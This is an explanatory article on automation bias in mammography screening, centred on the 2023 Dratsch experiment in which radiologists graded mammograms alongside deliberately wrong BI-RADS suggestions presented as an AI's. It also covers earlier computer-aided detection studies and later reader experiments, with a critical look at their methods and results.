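# How Wrong AI Suggestions Misled Radiologists Reading Mammograms: The 2023 Experiment by Dratsch and Colleagues

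## How mammograms are graded, and what automation bias is

Mammography is the X-ray examination of the breast, used mainly to screen women without symptoms for cancer. Since the late 1990s, radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have had software that points out possible cancers. Newer AI systems also propose an assessment of the whole examination. All of this software is sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is for the radiologist to catch its errors. One way this safeguard can fail is through automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observation. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong grades, presented as an AI's, could mislead radiologists.

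### What a radiologist does with a screening mammogram

A screening examination normally produces four images, two views of each breast. The radiologist looks for masses, specks of calcium (calcifications), tissue that looks pulled out of shape, and differences between the two breasts. The radiologist also compares the images with any earlier mammograms. Usually nothing needs follow-up, and the woman returns to routine screening. Otherwise the radiologist recalls her for more tests.

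Two numbers describe how well a reader does this. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that the reader correctly clears. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, put the usual sensitivity in practice at around 80%, so readers miss roughly one cancer in five. Both numbers are needed, since a reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity but a specificity of zero.

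Some countries guard against missed cancers by double reading, in which a second person examines the same mammogram, as in Britain's screening programme. The two readers usually decide separately, and if they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader settles it. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, as Prizemin (2011) noted in *Voting in CAD for Mammography*. A second reader, whether a person or software, helps only to the extent that it detects cancers the first reader misses.

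### The BI-RADS categories

Radiologists in many countries grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which the American College of Radiology maintains. The table below follows the College's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

| Category | Meaning | What normally follows | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms | Not applicable |
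| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy | Above 2%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | Biopsy | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proven | Treatment | Not applicable |

Category 4 covers almost the whole range of probability, while category 3 covers only a small part at the bottom. The boundary between them, at 2%, determines whether a woman has a needle biopsy.

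For a smooth, oval mass, a difference of one category changes what happens to the woman next. If the mass contains fat, it looks characteristically benign and belongs in category 2, and she returns for her next routine screen. If it is solid, free of calcium and sharply outlined, it can go into category 3. She then returns in six months, and usually again after that, until the mass has stayed the same for two or three years. If her earlier mammograms show that the mass is new or has grown, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013) advises against category 3 because the evidence favours a biopsy, which puts the mass in category 4. Placing a mass one category too high can therefore put a healthy woman through years of surveillance or an unnecessary procedure. If a cancer is placed too low, it can go untreated for six months (category 3 instead of 4) or until the next routine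 screen, a year or more away (category 2 instead of 3).

In everyday screening, the first grade is less detailed than this. The American College of Radiology discourages radiologists from assigning categories 3, 4 or 5 based on screening images alone. Instead, they normally assign category 0, get extra views or an ultrasound scan, and then give a final grade. The College discourages assigning category 3 straight from screening because radiologists who did so sent many women for needless follow-up and delayed the diagnosis of a small number of cancers.

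### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center studied how flight crews were affected as computers took over navigation and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for the errors people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a cockpit, this means the crew rely on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

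*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows the effect clearly. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they tracked a moving target, reported waypoints and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They were told that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six. Students without the aid missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never followed a wrong recommendation. Overestimating the aid's accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, because the students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, and it was actually right 94% of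 the time.

That result includes two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion. In mammography, a radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a small cluster of calcifications on an image that the software left unmarked. A radiologist makes an error of commission by recalling a woman because the software circled a harmless patch of overlapping tissue, when the radiologist would have seen nothing there without the software.

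The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The review linked the bias to people withdrawing attention from whatever the machine seems to be handling.

Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, the tendency for one piece of information to pull a judgement towards it. An anchor can come from any source, such as a colleague's earlier report or a remark on the referral form, while automation bias requires a machine. Anchoring can also change a grade without making it match the suggestion. For example, a radiologist who would have chosen category 2 might see a suggested 5 and settle on 3. An experiment that counts only full agreement with the machine would miss this shift.

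Justified reliance is harder to tell apart from bias. Skitka's students with the aid gave more correct responses overall than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid was usually right. Relying on such an aid is sensible, even though it will sometimes lead to errors. Following a wrong prompt looks like bias when better evidence was in plain view, as the gauges were. Mammogram readers have no gauge that is always right, so the natural comparison is with unaided reading of the same images. If readers find a cancer without the software but miss it with the software, the software has made their reading of that case worse, however reasonable their trust in it was.

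### What the older software did to readers

The first software of this kind in breast screening was computer-aided detection, or CAD. The product that British researchers studied most closely, the R2 ImageChecker, scanned a digitised mammogram and marked areas that might be abnormal. It did not rate how suspicious they were. In an early evaluation, it marked about 90% of cancers but made roughly two marks per case, so nearly all the marks a screening reader saw were false alarms. Readers in the British trial were told to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, so in principle the software could only add to what they had already found.

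In that trial, Taylor and colleagues tested whether CAD could help less qualified staff, particularly radiographers, replace a radiologist as second reader. Fifty readers went through 180 cases twice, once with the software's marks and once without. On average, the marks changed neither sensitivity nor specificity. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to look beyond that average and find out how often readers fail when the software has already failed. The trial included too few cases that the software had missed to measure this, so they put together a harder set of cases.

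Their new set held 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong place on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the marks. They had no warning that the software would do much worse than before, and the researchers matched the set to the old ones in size and other respects to keep it from standing out. Average sensitivity was 52%, so low that the researchers suspected the cases themselves were the cause. They then recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without the marks.

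| Type of case | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, software marked the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, software marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, software left no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, software left marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, software left no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The unaided readers reached a sensitivity of 68%. The cases were hard, but that does not explain the 16-point gap between the groups, which was widest for cancers on which the software had placed no marks. Six senior readers later reviewed the cancers knowing the answers, and from their comments Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the 30 were probably invisible on any mammogram. Excluding those six narrowed the gap to 12 points (61% with the software and 73% without it), which was still statistically significant.

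The comparison calls for caution because the researchers added the unaided group later, rather than assigning readers to the two groups at random. The aided group contained more radiologists, 12 of 20 against six of 19, so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain its lower score. Half the cases were cancers, far more than in real screening, although this was true for both groups. A more serious problem is that the aided readers may have learned in the original trial to treat an unmarked film as probably normal. That would have been a fair conclusion, since in each of that trial's 60-case sets only one or two unmarked films showed a cancer, while six to eleven were normal. In the new set, nine showed a cancer and 18 were normal, and the researchers did not tell the readers that the odds had changed. Alberdi and colleagues conceded that using the absence of marks in this way could be rational.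 Their experiment is better evidence of how much harm a reader's trust does once the software deteriorates than of how often that happens in a clinic.

The readers seem not to have noticed the change. Only ten of the 20 returned the final questionnaire. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

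Readers were supposed to have examined the film before checking the software's marks, but a film without marks still misled some of them. Perhaps they searched less carefully. Alberdi and colleagues also thought it likely that some readers had seen the abnormality, were unsure about it, and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Those readers would have been using the software to judge abnormalities, though its makers had built it to find them. The trade outlet Patient Care reported similar results from a separate reader study. Of the cancers that CAD didn't mark, doctors identified 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. For the cancers it did mark, the figure hardly changed (82.7% and 83.1%).

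Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the original trial of 50 readers and 180 cases and asked whether its null result hid effects in opposite directions. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the fraction of readers who missed it without CAD. For each reader they calculated a discriminating ability:

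discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% scores 0.65, and someone who recalls women at random scores zero. The researchers then used regression to estimate the chance that a reader of given ability would recall a cancer of given difficulty with and without the marks, and calculated the difference.

For the 44 readers who scored below 0.65, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, who scored higher, CAD lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), from about 40% to about 26%.

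This result is striking, but it rests on little data. Six readers and 15 cancers make at most 90 decisions, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, in what they described as an exploratory analysis. Regression to the mean is also a problem, because people picked out for a high score on one occasion tend to score lower on the next, with or without software. The researchers doubted that this mattered much, because discriminating ability and sensitivity were only weakly related among their readers. They may be right, but six readers are too few to settle the question. A simpler finding from the same data is better supported. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. It tended to fail on the same cancers that people missed, which made it less useful as a second check.

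Nearly all of this harm came from errors of omission. In the 2004 experiment, aided readers did slightly better than unaided ones on normal films with false marks, so there was no sign of errors of commission. The average case had two marks, which gave the aided readers plenty of practice in ignoring them. *The message matters*, a later paper on how CAD presents its advice, reports that wrong marks did lead to more false alarms in other experiments.

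A system that suggests a BI-RADS grade gives the radiologist much less to ignore than one that marks the film, because it produces only one grade per examination. The grade is on the same scale the radiologist is about to use, and it implies a course of action. Suggesting category 2 for a film that shows a cancer amounts to advice to send the woman home, whereas the radiologist has to decide what a missing mark means. Accepting that advice would be an error of commission, but it would have the same consequence as an error of omission, a missed cancer. The experiments with marks could not show how often radiologists would accept such a grade or whether long experience would protect them, and both questions were still open in 2023.

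## The 2023 experiment: design, results and limits

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and had made 12 wrong on purpose.

### The readers, the images and the purported AI

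The researchers sorted the readers into three groups by experience. In the trade press, Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the time the readers had spent on mammography, while AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives longer figures that appear to cover all their years in radiology.

| Group | Readers | Average time in mammography | Average time in radiology |
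|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 2.8 years |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 5.4 years |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months (10.8 years) | 15.2 years |

The beginners' average of five months' experience is uncertain. An article for patients, *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), gives their experience as zero to two months. Both figures can be right only if "zero to two" describes the typical beginner and a few others raised the average. Either way, these readers were new to mammography, and the "moderately experienced" group had only about a year of experience. The 22 readers in a British reader study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had between three and 36 years. Only the five experts in the 2023 experiment had comparable experience.

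The suggestions appeared in software that imitated a working product. Screenshots described in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes Radiology, show a mammogram loading, the program evaluating it, and the result with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. The display also worked without the heatmap. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that the readers believed the system was a newly developed AI product. OECD's *AI-Induced Automation Bias Reduces Mammogram Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's monitor of AI incidents, also mistakenly treats the wrong grades as the output of a real AI system.

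The mammograms dated from 2017 to 2019. The readers first read ten training cases, all with correct suggestions, which according to Sánchez served to establish the system's credibility. They then read 40 test cases, 28 with the correct category suggested and 12 with a wrong one. Choosing the suggestions by hand let the researchers fix the number of errors in a short test, which would be hard to do with a real system.

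### Grades under right and wrong suggestions

The table shows the average percentage of mammograms that readers in each group graded correctly. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much readers within a group differed from one another.

| Group | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% (SD 11.7) | 19.8% (SD 14.0) | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (SD 10.1) | 24.8% (SD 11.6) | 56.5 points |
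| Very experienced | 82.3% (SD 4.2) | 45.5% (SD 9.1) | 36.8 points |

All three differences were statistically significant (P < .001 for the first two groups and P = .003 for the experts). On average, beginners correctly graded between two and three of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms, moderately experienced readers three, and experts five or six.

Those percentages fit 11 wrongly labelled cases better than 12. Five experts grading 12 cases each make 60 decisions, and no whole number of correct grades out of 60 gives 45.5%, but 25 out of 55 does. The other two groups' figures also match 11 cases per reader (24 and 30 correct grades out of 121). Perhaps one case was dropped from the analysis. The calculations below use the published count of 12, and the difference has little effect on them.

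The readers did not simply copy the AI's suggestions. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes Dratsch and colleagues' worry that radiologists who trust an AI may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them". A reader who always did that would score 100% when the suggestion was right and zero when it was wrong. But when the suggestion was right, every group still departed from it in about a fifth of cases. Surprisingly, this included the experts. Some of those disagreements may be mistakes, but the boundaries between BI-RADS categories are also debatable, and an experienced radiologist may dispute a grade that the researchers counted as correct.

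Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", a score for how far a reader's BI-RADS grades followed the suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the average score was 4.0 (SD 1.8) for beginners, 2.4 (SD 1.5) for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 (SD 0.8) for experts. The beginners differed significantly from both other groups (P = .044 and P = .009). Beginners therefore seem to have been the easiest to push into grading too high, but the groups may rank differently when the suggested category is too low. The scores cannot be converted into a number of women recalled.

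The beginners were less confident in their own grades than the other two groups. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own grading skill a median of two. The system had been right on 70% of the test cases, or 76% including the opening ten. Although the rating scale is not a percentage, a nine suggests that many beginners had noticed few of the 12 errors. Skitka's students, by contrast, had slightly underestimated their aid's accuracy.

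Reading times, measured in batches of ten mammograms, fell over the course of the experiment for both inexperienced and experienced readers. The readers could have been checking the images less carefully as they came to trust the system, or they could just as well have been getting used to unfamiliar software, as happens in most reader studies. Because no group used the same software without suggestions, it is impossible to distinguish these explanations from the reading times alone.

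### Overall accuracy, and what copying would have scored

If the published rates apply to the 40 test cases, a beginner's accuracy over the whole test was:

0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%

The same calculation gives about 64% for the moderately experienced readers and 71% for the experts. A reader who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70%, so two of the three groups did worse than that, and the experts did better by about half a case in 40.

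The average beginner corrected 2.4 of the 12 wrong suggestions but gave a wrong grade in 5.7 of the 28 cases where the suggestion was right. The average expert corrected 5.5 of the 12 and gave a wrong grade in 5.0 of the other 28. Compared with accepting every suggestion, independent judgement therefore raised the number of correct grades only for the experts, who corrected slightly more errors than they introduced.

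The sum generalises to other error rates. If *e* is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, *c* is the reader's accuracy when it is right, and *w* is the reader's accuracy when it is wrong, then:

aided accuracy = (1 − *e*)*c* + *ew*

| Group | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 80.5% |
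| Copying every suggestion | 70% | 95% |

If the AI had an error rate of 5%, all three groups would do better than they did in the experiment but fall much further behind simply copying the AI. Beginners would make most of their errors on cases the AI got right (about 19 in every 100 mammograms, against four on cases it got wrong). Setting the formula equal to 1 − *e* gives the AI error rate at which reading and copying are equally accurate. This rate is about 51% for beginners, 43% for the moderately experienced and 28% for experts.

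Copying is still not a sensible way to read mammograms, because it guarantees that nobody catches the system's errors. The score also treats all wrong grades alike, whether or not they change what happens to the woman. Some researchers score the consequences instead. In a later experiment with residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an answer counted as accurate if it fell in the same management group as the true category, with 1 and 2 together and 4 and 5 together.

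The figures in the 5% column hold only if *c* and *w* would stay the same when the AI is wrong less often, and they probably would not. Readers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so *w* could fall below the figures measured here. If errors are frequent and obvious, readers may distrust the system, which would raise *w* but lower *c* because they would also reject more good suggestions. The type of error also matters. The researchers chose these 12 errors, whereas a real system's mistakes may cluster on images that people also find hard, as the older CAD software's did in the British trial. The table illustrates how the error rate affects the total, and its right-hand column is not a forecast.

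### What the missing unaided readings leave open

The experiment compares radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with correct suggestions to their accuracy on different mammograms with wrong ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes the images as identical under right and wrong advice, which would rule out any difference in difficulty. That looks like a misreading, since Dratsch and colleagues describe a single set of 40 mammograms, 12 of which had a wrong suggestion. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared readers using the system with readers working without it.

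Some notation shows what this omission costs. Let *u*₁ be a reader's unaided accuracy on the cases that had right suggestions, and *u*₂ the unaided accuracy on the cases that had wrong ones. The measured difference then has three parts:

*c* − *w* = (*c* − *u*₁) + (*u*₁ − *u*₂) + (*u*₂ − *w*)

Beginners graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 20% when they were wrong. This 60-point gap combines the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. The experiment measured only the total. If beginners working alone would have graded half of each set correctly, right suggestions added 30 points and wrong ones removed 30. If they would have scored 60% on the set with right suggestions and 30% on the set with wrong ones, the help was 20 points, the difference in difficulty 30, and the harm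 only 10. Both hypothetical cases fit the published results equally well. Reports that wrong advice cut beginners' accuracy from 80% to 20% attribute the whole gap to harm, but part of it would be the benefit of right suggestions even if the two sets were equally hard.

The difficulty of the images is unlikely to explain all of the results. With correct suggestions, the three groups scored within three points of one another, although the experts had read mammograms for a decade and the beginners for a few months. The experts should have been clearly ahead if the suggestions had no influence, so the small gap is evidence that correct suggestions improved the beginners' scores. The degree of bias is the evidence that wrong suggestions did harm. Difficult images cause mistakes, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why those mistakes would lean towards the suggested grade. Some mistakes could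 still match the suggestion by chance, because a plausible wrong suggestion may be the same mistake a reader would have made alone.

The percentage correct is a looser measure of influence because it counts any wrong grade, whether or not it matches the AI's suggestion. The study of residents used a stricter definition and recorded automation bias only when the answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That excludes unrelated mistakes, but also grades that moved only part of the way towards the suggestion. The percentage correct can therefore overstate anchoring, while the stricter definition can understate it. Only unaided readings show what the grade would have been without the suggestion.

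The 2023 results support the conclusion that wrong AI suggestions misled readers, but without unaided readings for comparison, they give no reliable estimate of how much. Dratsch planned to fill part of this gap by comparing the eye movements of radiologists using AI with those of radiologists working without it, according to Fischer's *New research highlights the risk of automation bias in radiology* (2023). Later experiments included unaided readings. In one, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

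### A small expert group and an artificial test

The experiment included only five experts, which limits what it can show about experienced radiologists in general. A rough 95% confidence interval for their accuracy under wrong suggestions, calculated from their standard deviation, runs from 34% to 57%. Even 57% is far below their 82% accuracy under right suggestions, so the finding that they did worse under wrong suggestions holds despite the small group. The exact size of their advantage over the other groups is uncertain, however. The interval also accounts only for the choice of readers, not the choice of mammograms. With only a dozen wrongly labelled mammograms, one case moves a reader's score by about eight points, and a different dozen might have given quite different results.

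Sánchez objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. The size of the gap depends on what counts as an error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations, pooled results for Transpara, a commercial system. False positives ranged from about 72% at a low threshold for suspicion to about 11% at a high one. False negatives ranged from 0.02% to 0.12%, partly because few women at screening have cancer. These figures measure errors in flagging examinations rather than in assigning BI-RADS grades, so neither range shows directly how realistic 30% was.

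The high error rate can be defended on practical grounds, because at 5% a 40-case test would contain only two wrong suggestions, too few to measure anything about an individual reader. Frequent errors should also have made the readers more suspicious. If they still followed many of the wrong suggestions, a system that seldom errs might mislead them even more often when it does. That argument holds only as far as readers noticed the errors, and the beginners' rating of nine out of ten suggests that many did not.

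The ten correct cases at the start are harder to defend as a sample of the system's later performance. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, while one that is right 70% of the time has a chance of under 3%. The opening set therefore gave readers good reason to think the system was much more accurate than it then proved to be. The British reader study instead gave its readers 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision beside the true answer, so they could see where the two disagreed. The best defence of the 2023 design is that trust in a real product also builds up before the product fails. Software can get worse after an update or a change of X-ray equipment, and Alberdi and colleagues had already shown how readers fare when a familiar system deteriorates without warning.

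No patient's treatment depended on the grades, so the readers may have taken less care and relied more on the suggestions. But the stakes were equally low for the 28 cases with correct suggestions, so a general lack of effort cannot by itself explain why the errors followed the AI's suggestions. It is also unclear whether radiologists would be more cautious in a clinic. In the RSNA release, Dratsch cited the "repetitive and highly standardized nature of mammography screening" as a reason for concern once AI enters the workflow. A radiologist with a long list of mostly normal examinations has more reason to save effort than a volunteer with 50. The experiment cannot show whether low stakes or a heavy workload has the stronger effect.

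### Bias or reasonable deference

Dratsch and colleagues call this result automation bias. There is a serious objection to applying that term to the beginners, because it is hard to say what they should have done instead. They had read mammograms for only a few months, thought poorly of their own grading and had just used the system on ten cases in which it made no errors. It is sensible for someone in that position to follow a source that seems much more reliable. The average beginner scored 62% but would have scored 70% by copying the system, so judged by total score alone, beginners trusted it too little.

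Dratsch and colleagues described an ideal in which radiologists accept only the suggestions that improve on their own judgement. A radiologist who did that would do better than one who copied every suggestion or one who worked alone, but would have to recognise which suggestions were wrong. A beginner who cannot tell a category 3 mass from a category 4 mass has no firm observation to check a suggestion against, whereas the students in Skitka's experiment could check theirs against their gauges.

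The charge of bias fits the experts better. After ten years of mammography they presumably had their own views on most of the images, yet they gave the correct grade on fewer than half of the wrongly labelled ones. Even so, some loss of accuracy would be reasonable. An expert who is undecided between categories 3 and 4 should give some weight to a second opinion that has been reliable so far, and will sometimes choose the wrong category as a result. To show bias in the strict sense, the researchers would have needed each expert's unaided grade and a measure of how sure the expert was of it. They could then have checked whether the suggestions changed the experts' grades more than the AI's record justified.

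In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave two main reasons for revising a grade after seeing an AI's output, in fairly even proportions. Either the output had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, or they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When their confidence changed but the grade did not, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Looking again at an overlooked finding is a proper use of the software. Becoming surer of a grade because the AI's grade matches is closer to what critics of automation fear, though agreement from a reliable source is also evidence that the grade is right.

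It is also uncertain whether the bias was specific to automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Dratsch and colleagues did not test wrong grades attributed to a colleague, so their readers may have been deferring to a machine in particular or to any adviser they believed to be competent.

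## Later experiments with wrong AI advice

The 2023 experiment did not measure how well its radiologists graded the same mammograms without AI. Several later teams had their readers assess each case both with and without AI. Most of these teams also used a working AI system rather than a purported one.

### Cancers the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, closer to the five experts in the 2023 experiment than to its beginners. They read all the cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. The system marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100, and the readers saw every mark that scored 10 or more.

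The researchers picked cases on which the software often failed. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cancer-free examinations.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, which corresponds to ten cancers found unaided and five or six found with the AI. In the notation used earlier for the 2023 results, the 32-point drop estimates *u*₂ − *w*, the harm from wrong advice. Differences in difficulty cannot inflate this estimate, because both readings used the same images. The misses were errors of omission, as in the 2004 CAD experiment, where the gap for unmarked cancers was 25 points.

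On the false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Working alone, the typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of these 14 women. The scores beside the AI's prompts may explain the improvement, because a radiologist could easily take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram that the AI marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The researchers counted it as a false alarm because the marks passed the display threshold of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on this mammogram without the AI, and only two did with it.

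An earlier Swedish experiment makes that explanation more plausible. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also used Lunit software, but they treated any examination scoring below 40 as negative. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, their sensitivity after double reading and discussion fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had previously missed.

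In the individual readings behind those totals, readers switched from flagging a mammogram to clearing it 168 times, and from clearing to flagging six times. About a third of the switches to "clear" (57) were mistakes. Nearly all of them concerned mammograms that the reader had first graded 3 on a five-point scale, so readers deferred to the AI mainly where they had been unsure. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues concluded that the AI had shifted the radiologists towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity (69% and 96% when it worked alone). A greater reluctance to recall may likewise explain both the missed cancers and the avoided false alarms in the British experiment.

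Both experiments have a weakness in that everyone read without AI first, and readers may call back fewer women the second time for reasons unrelated to the software. The British eye-tracking data offer some evidence against that explanation.

### What the readers looked at

A fixation is a short pause of the eyes on one spot, during which a person takes in detail. On the cancers that the AI missed, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it.

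These figures come from the researchers' abstract, and press reports differ on the second pair. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports them for the false alarms but gives the pair as 54 and 56 seconds. The abstract is probably right, because Hall also quotes the researchers describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false alarms.

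The same researchers reported that correct suggestions did not change the readers' fixations. If the readers had only become faster or less careful by the second round, their gaze should have changed on those cases too. But the test included only six cancer-free cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, which is too few to tell whether readers also search less when the AI is right to mark nothing. They would be expected to search less if the lack of marks reassures them.

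The changes in gaze were small. At the lower rate, a reader would make about 13 fixations in a 30-second reading instead of 14. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search, but one missing fixation seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have seen a cancer and dismissed it because it was unmarked, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected in 2004. The average fixation rate cannot distinguish these readers from those who never looked at the cancer.

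The readers knew mammography well but had little experience working with AI. With more practice, they might learn where the software fails, or they might come to trust it more.

### Grades shifted by one category, with and without heatmaps

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the 2023 design, published in European Radiology in 2026 as *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed a malignancy, in each of three conditions: without AI, with an AI's suggested grade, and with the grade plus a heatmap. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the suggested grades by one category, which was enough to matter but still believable.

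In half of the altered readings, radiologists saw the AI's grade before giving their own. They followed the wrong grade in 65 of these 180 readings (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In the other half, they gave a grade first and then saw the AI's. They switched from a correct grade to the AI's wrong one in 61 of those 180 readings (33.9%). The researchers classed these switches as anchoring.

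The 33.9% is the stronger evidence of influence because it reflects readers giving up correct grades after seeing wrong advice. A reader who sees a wrong grade in advance and agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone, and these radiologists were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases when they read unaided. The 2023 experiment could not detect whether readers gave up correct grades, because they never gave a grade before seeing the suggestion.

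The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong grade in 25 of the 60 readings in which it came first (41.7%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%). The difference is in the same direction as in the 2023 experiment, but with only two radiologists and 60 readings in each group, one unusually trusting or sceptical reader could have produced it.

With heatmaps, the overall rates fell to 17.8% when the AI's grade came first and 17.2% when it came second. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how strongly each region of an image contributed to a network's output and colours the image accordingly. A radiologist can use such a map to check whether the grade is based on the mass or on something irrelevant, like a skin fold. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of following a wrong grade shown first were 0.56 times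 the odds without heatmaps (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The raw counts give a ratio of about 0.38, a considerably larger benefit.

The heatmaps probably do not explain all of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope describes the conditions as "sequential", lists the heatmap round third, and mentions no readers who did it earlier. The design was "fully crossed", which means that every reader read every case in every condition but does not specify the order. If the heatmap round always came last, the radiologists had already spent a round with an AI that was wrong on at least 30% of cases. A month's gap would help them forget particular images, but not necessarily that the AI was unreliable. Giving half of the readers the heatmaps in the second round would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of experience with the AI.

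The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps seem more useful than they are. They changed the grade after the AI had produced it. If they left the heatmap alone, it still reflected the AI's original assessment, and a reader could have seen a benign grade beside a map that highlighted a suspicious mass. Readers don't get this clue when an AI makes its own mistake, because the grade and the heatmap come from the same faulty computation.

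This may partly explain why the heatmaps in the 2023 display did not prevent large errors. Dratsch and colleagues had chosen the grades themselves, so the heatmaps could not show how a wrong grade had been computed. Their beginners were also new to mammography, and a coloured patch is little help to someone who cannot yet judge the tissue beneath it. The heatmaps may still have prevented some errors, but the researchers did not compare results with and without them.

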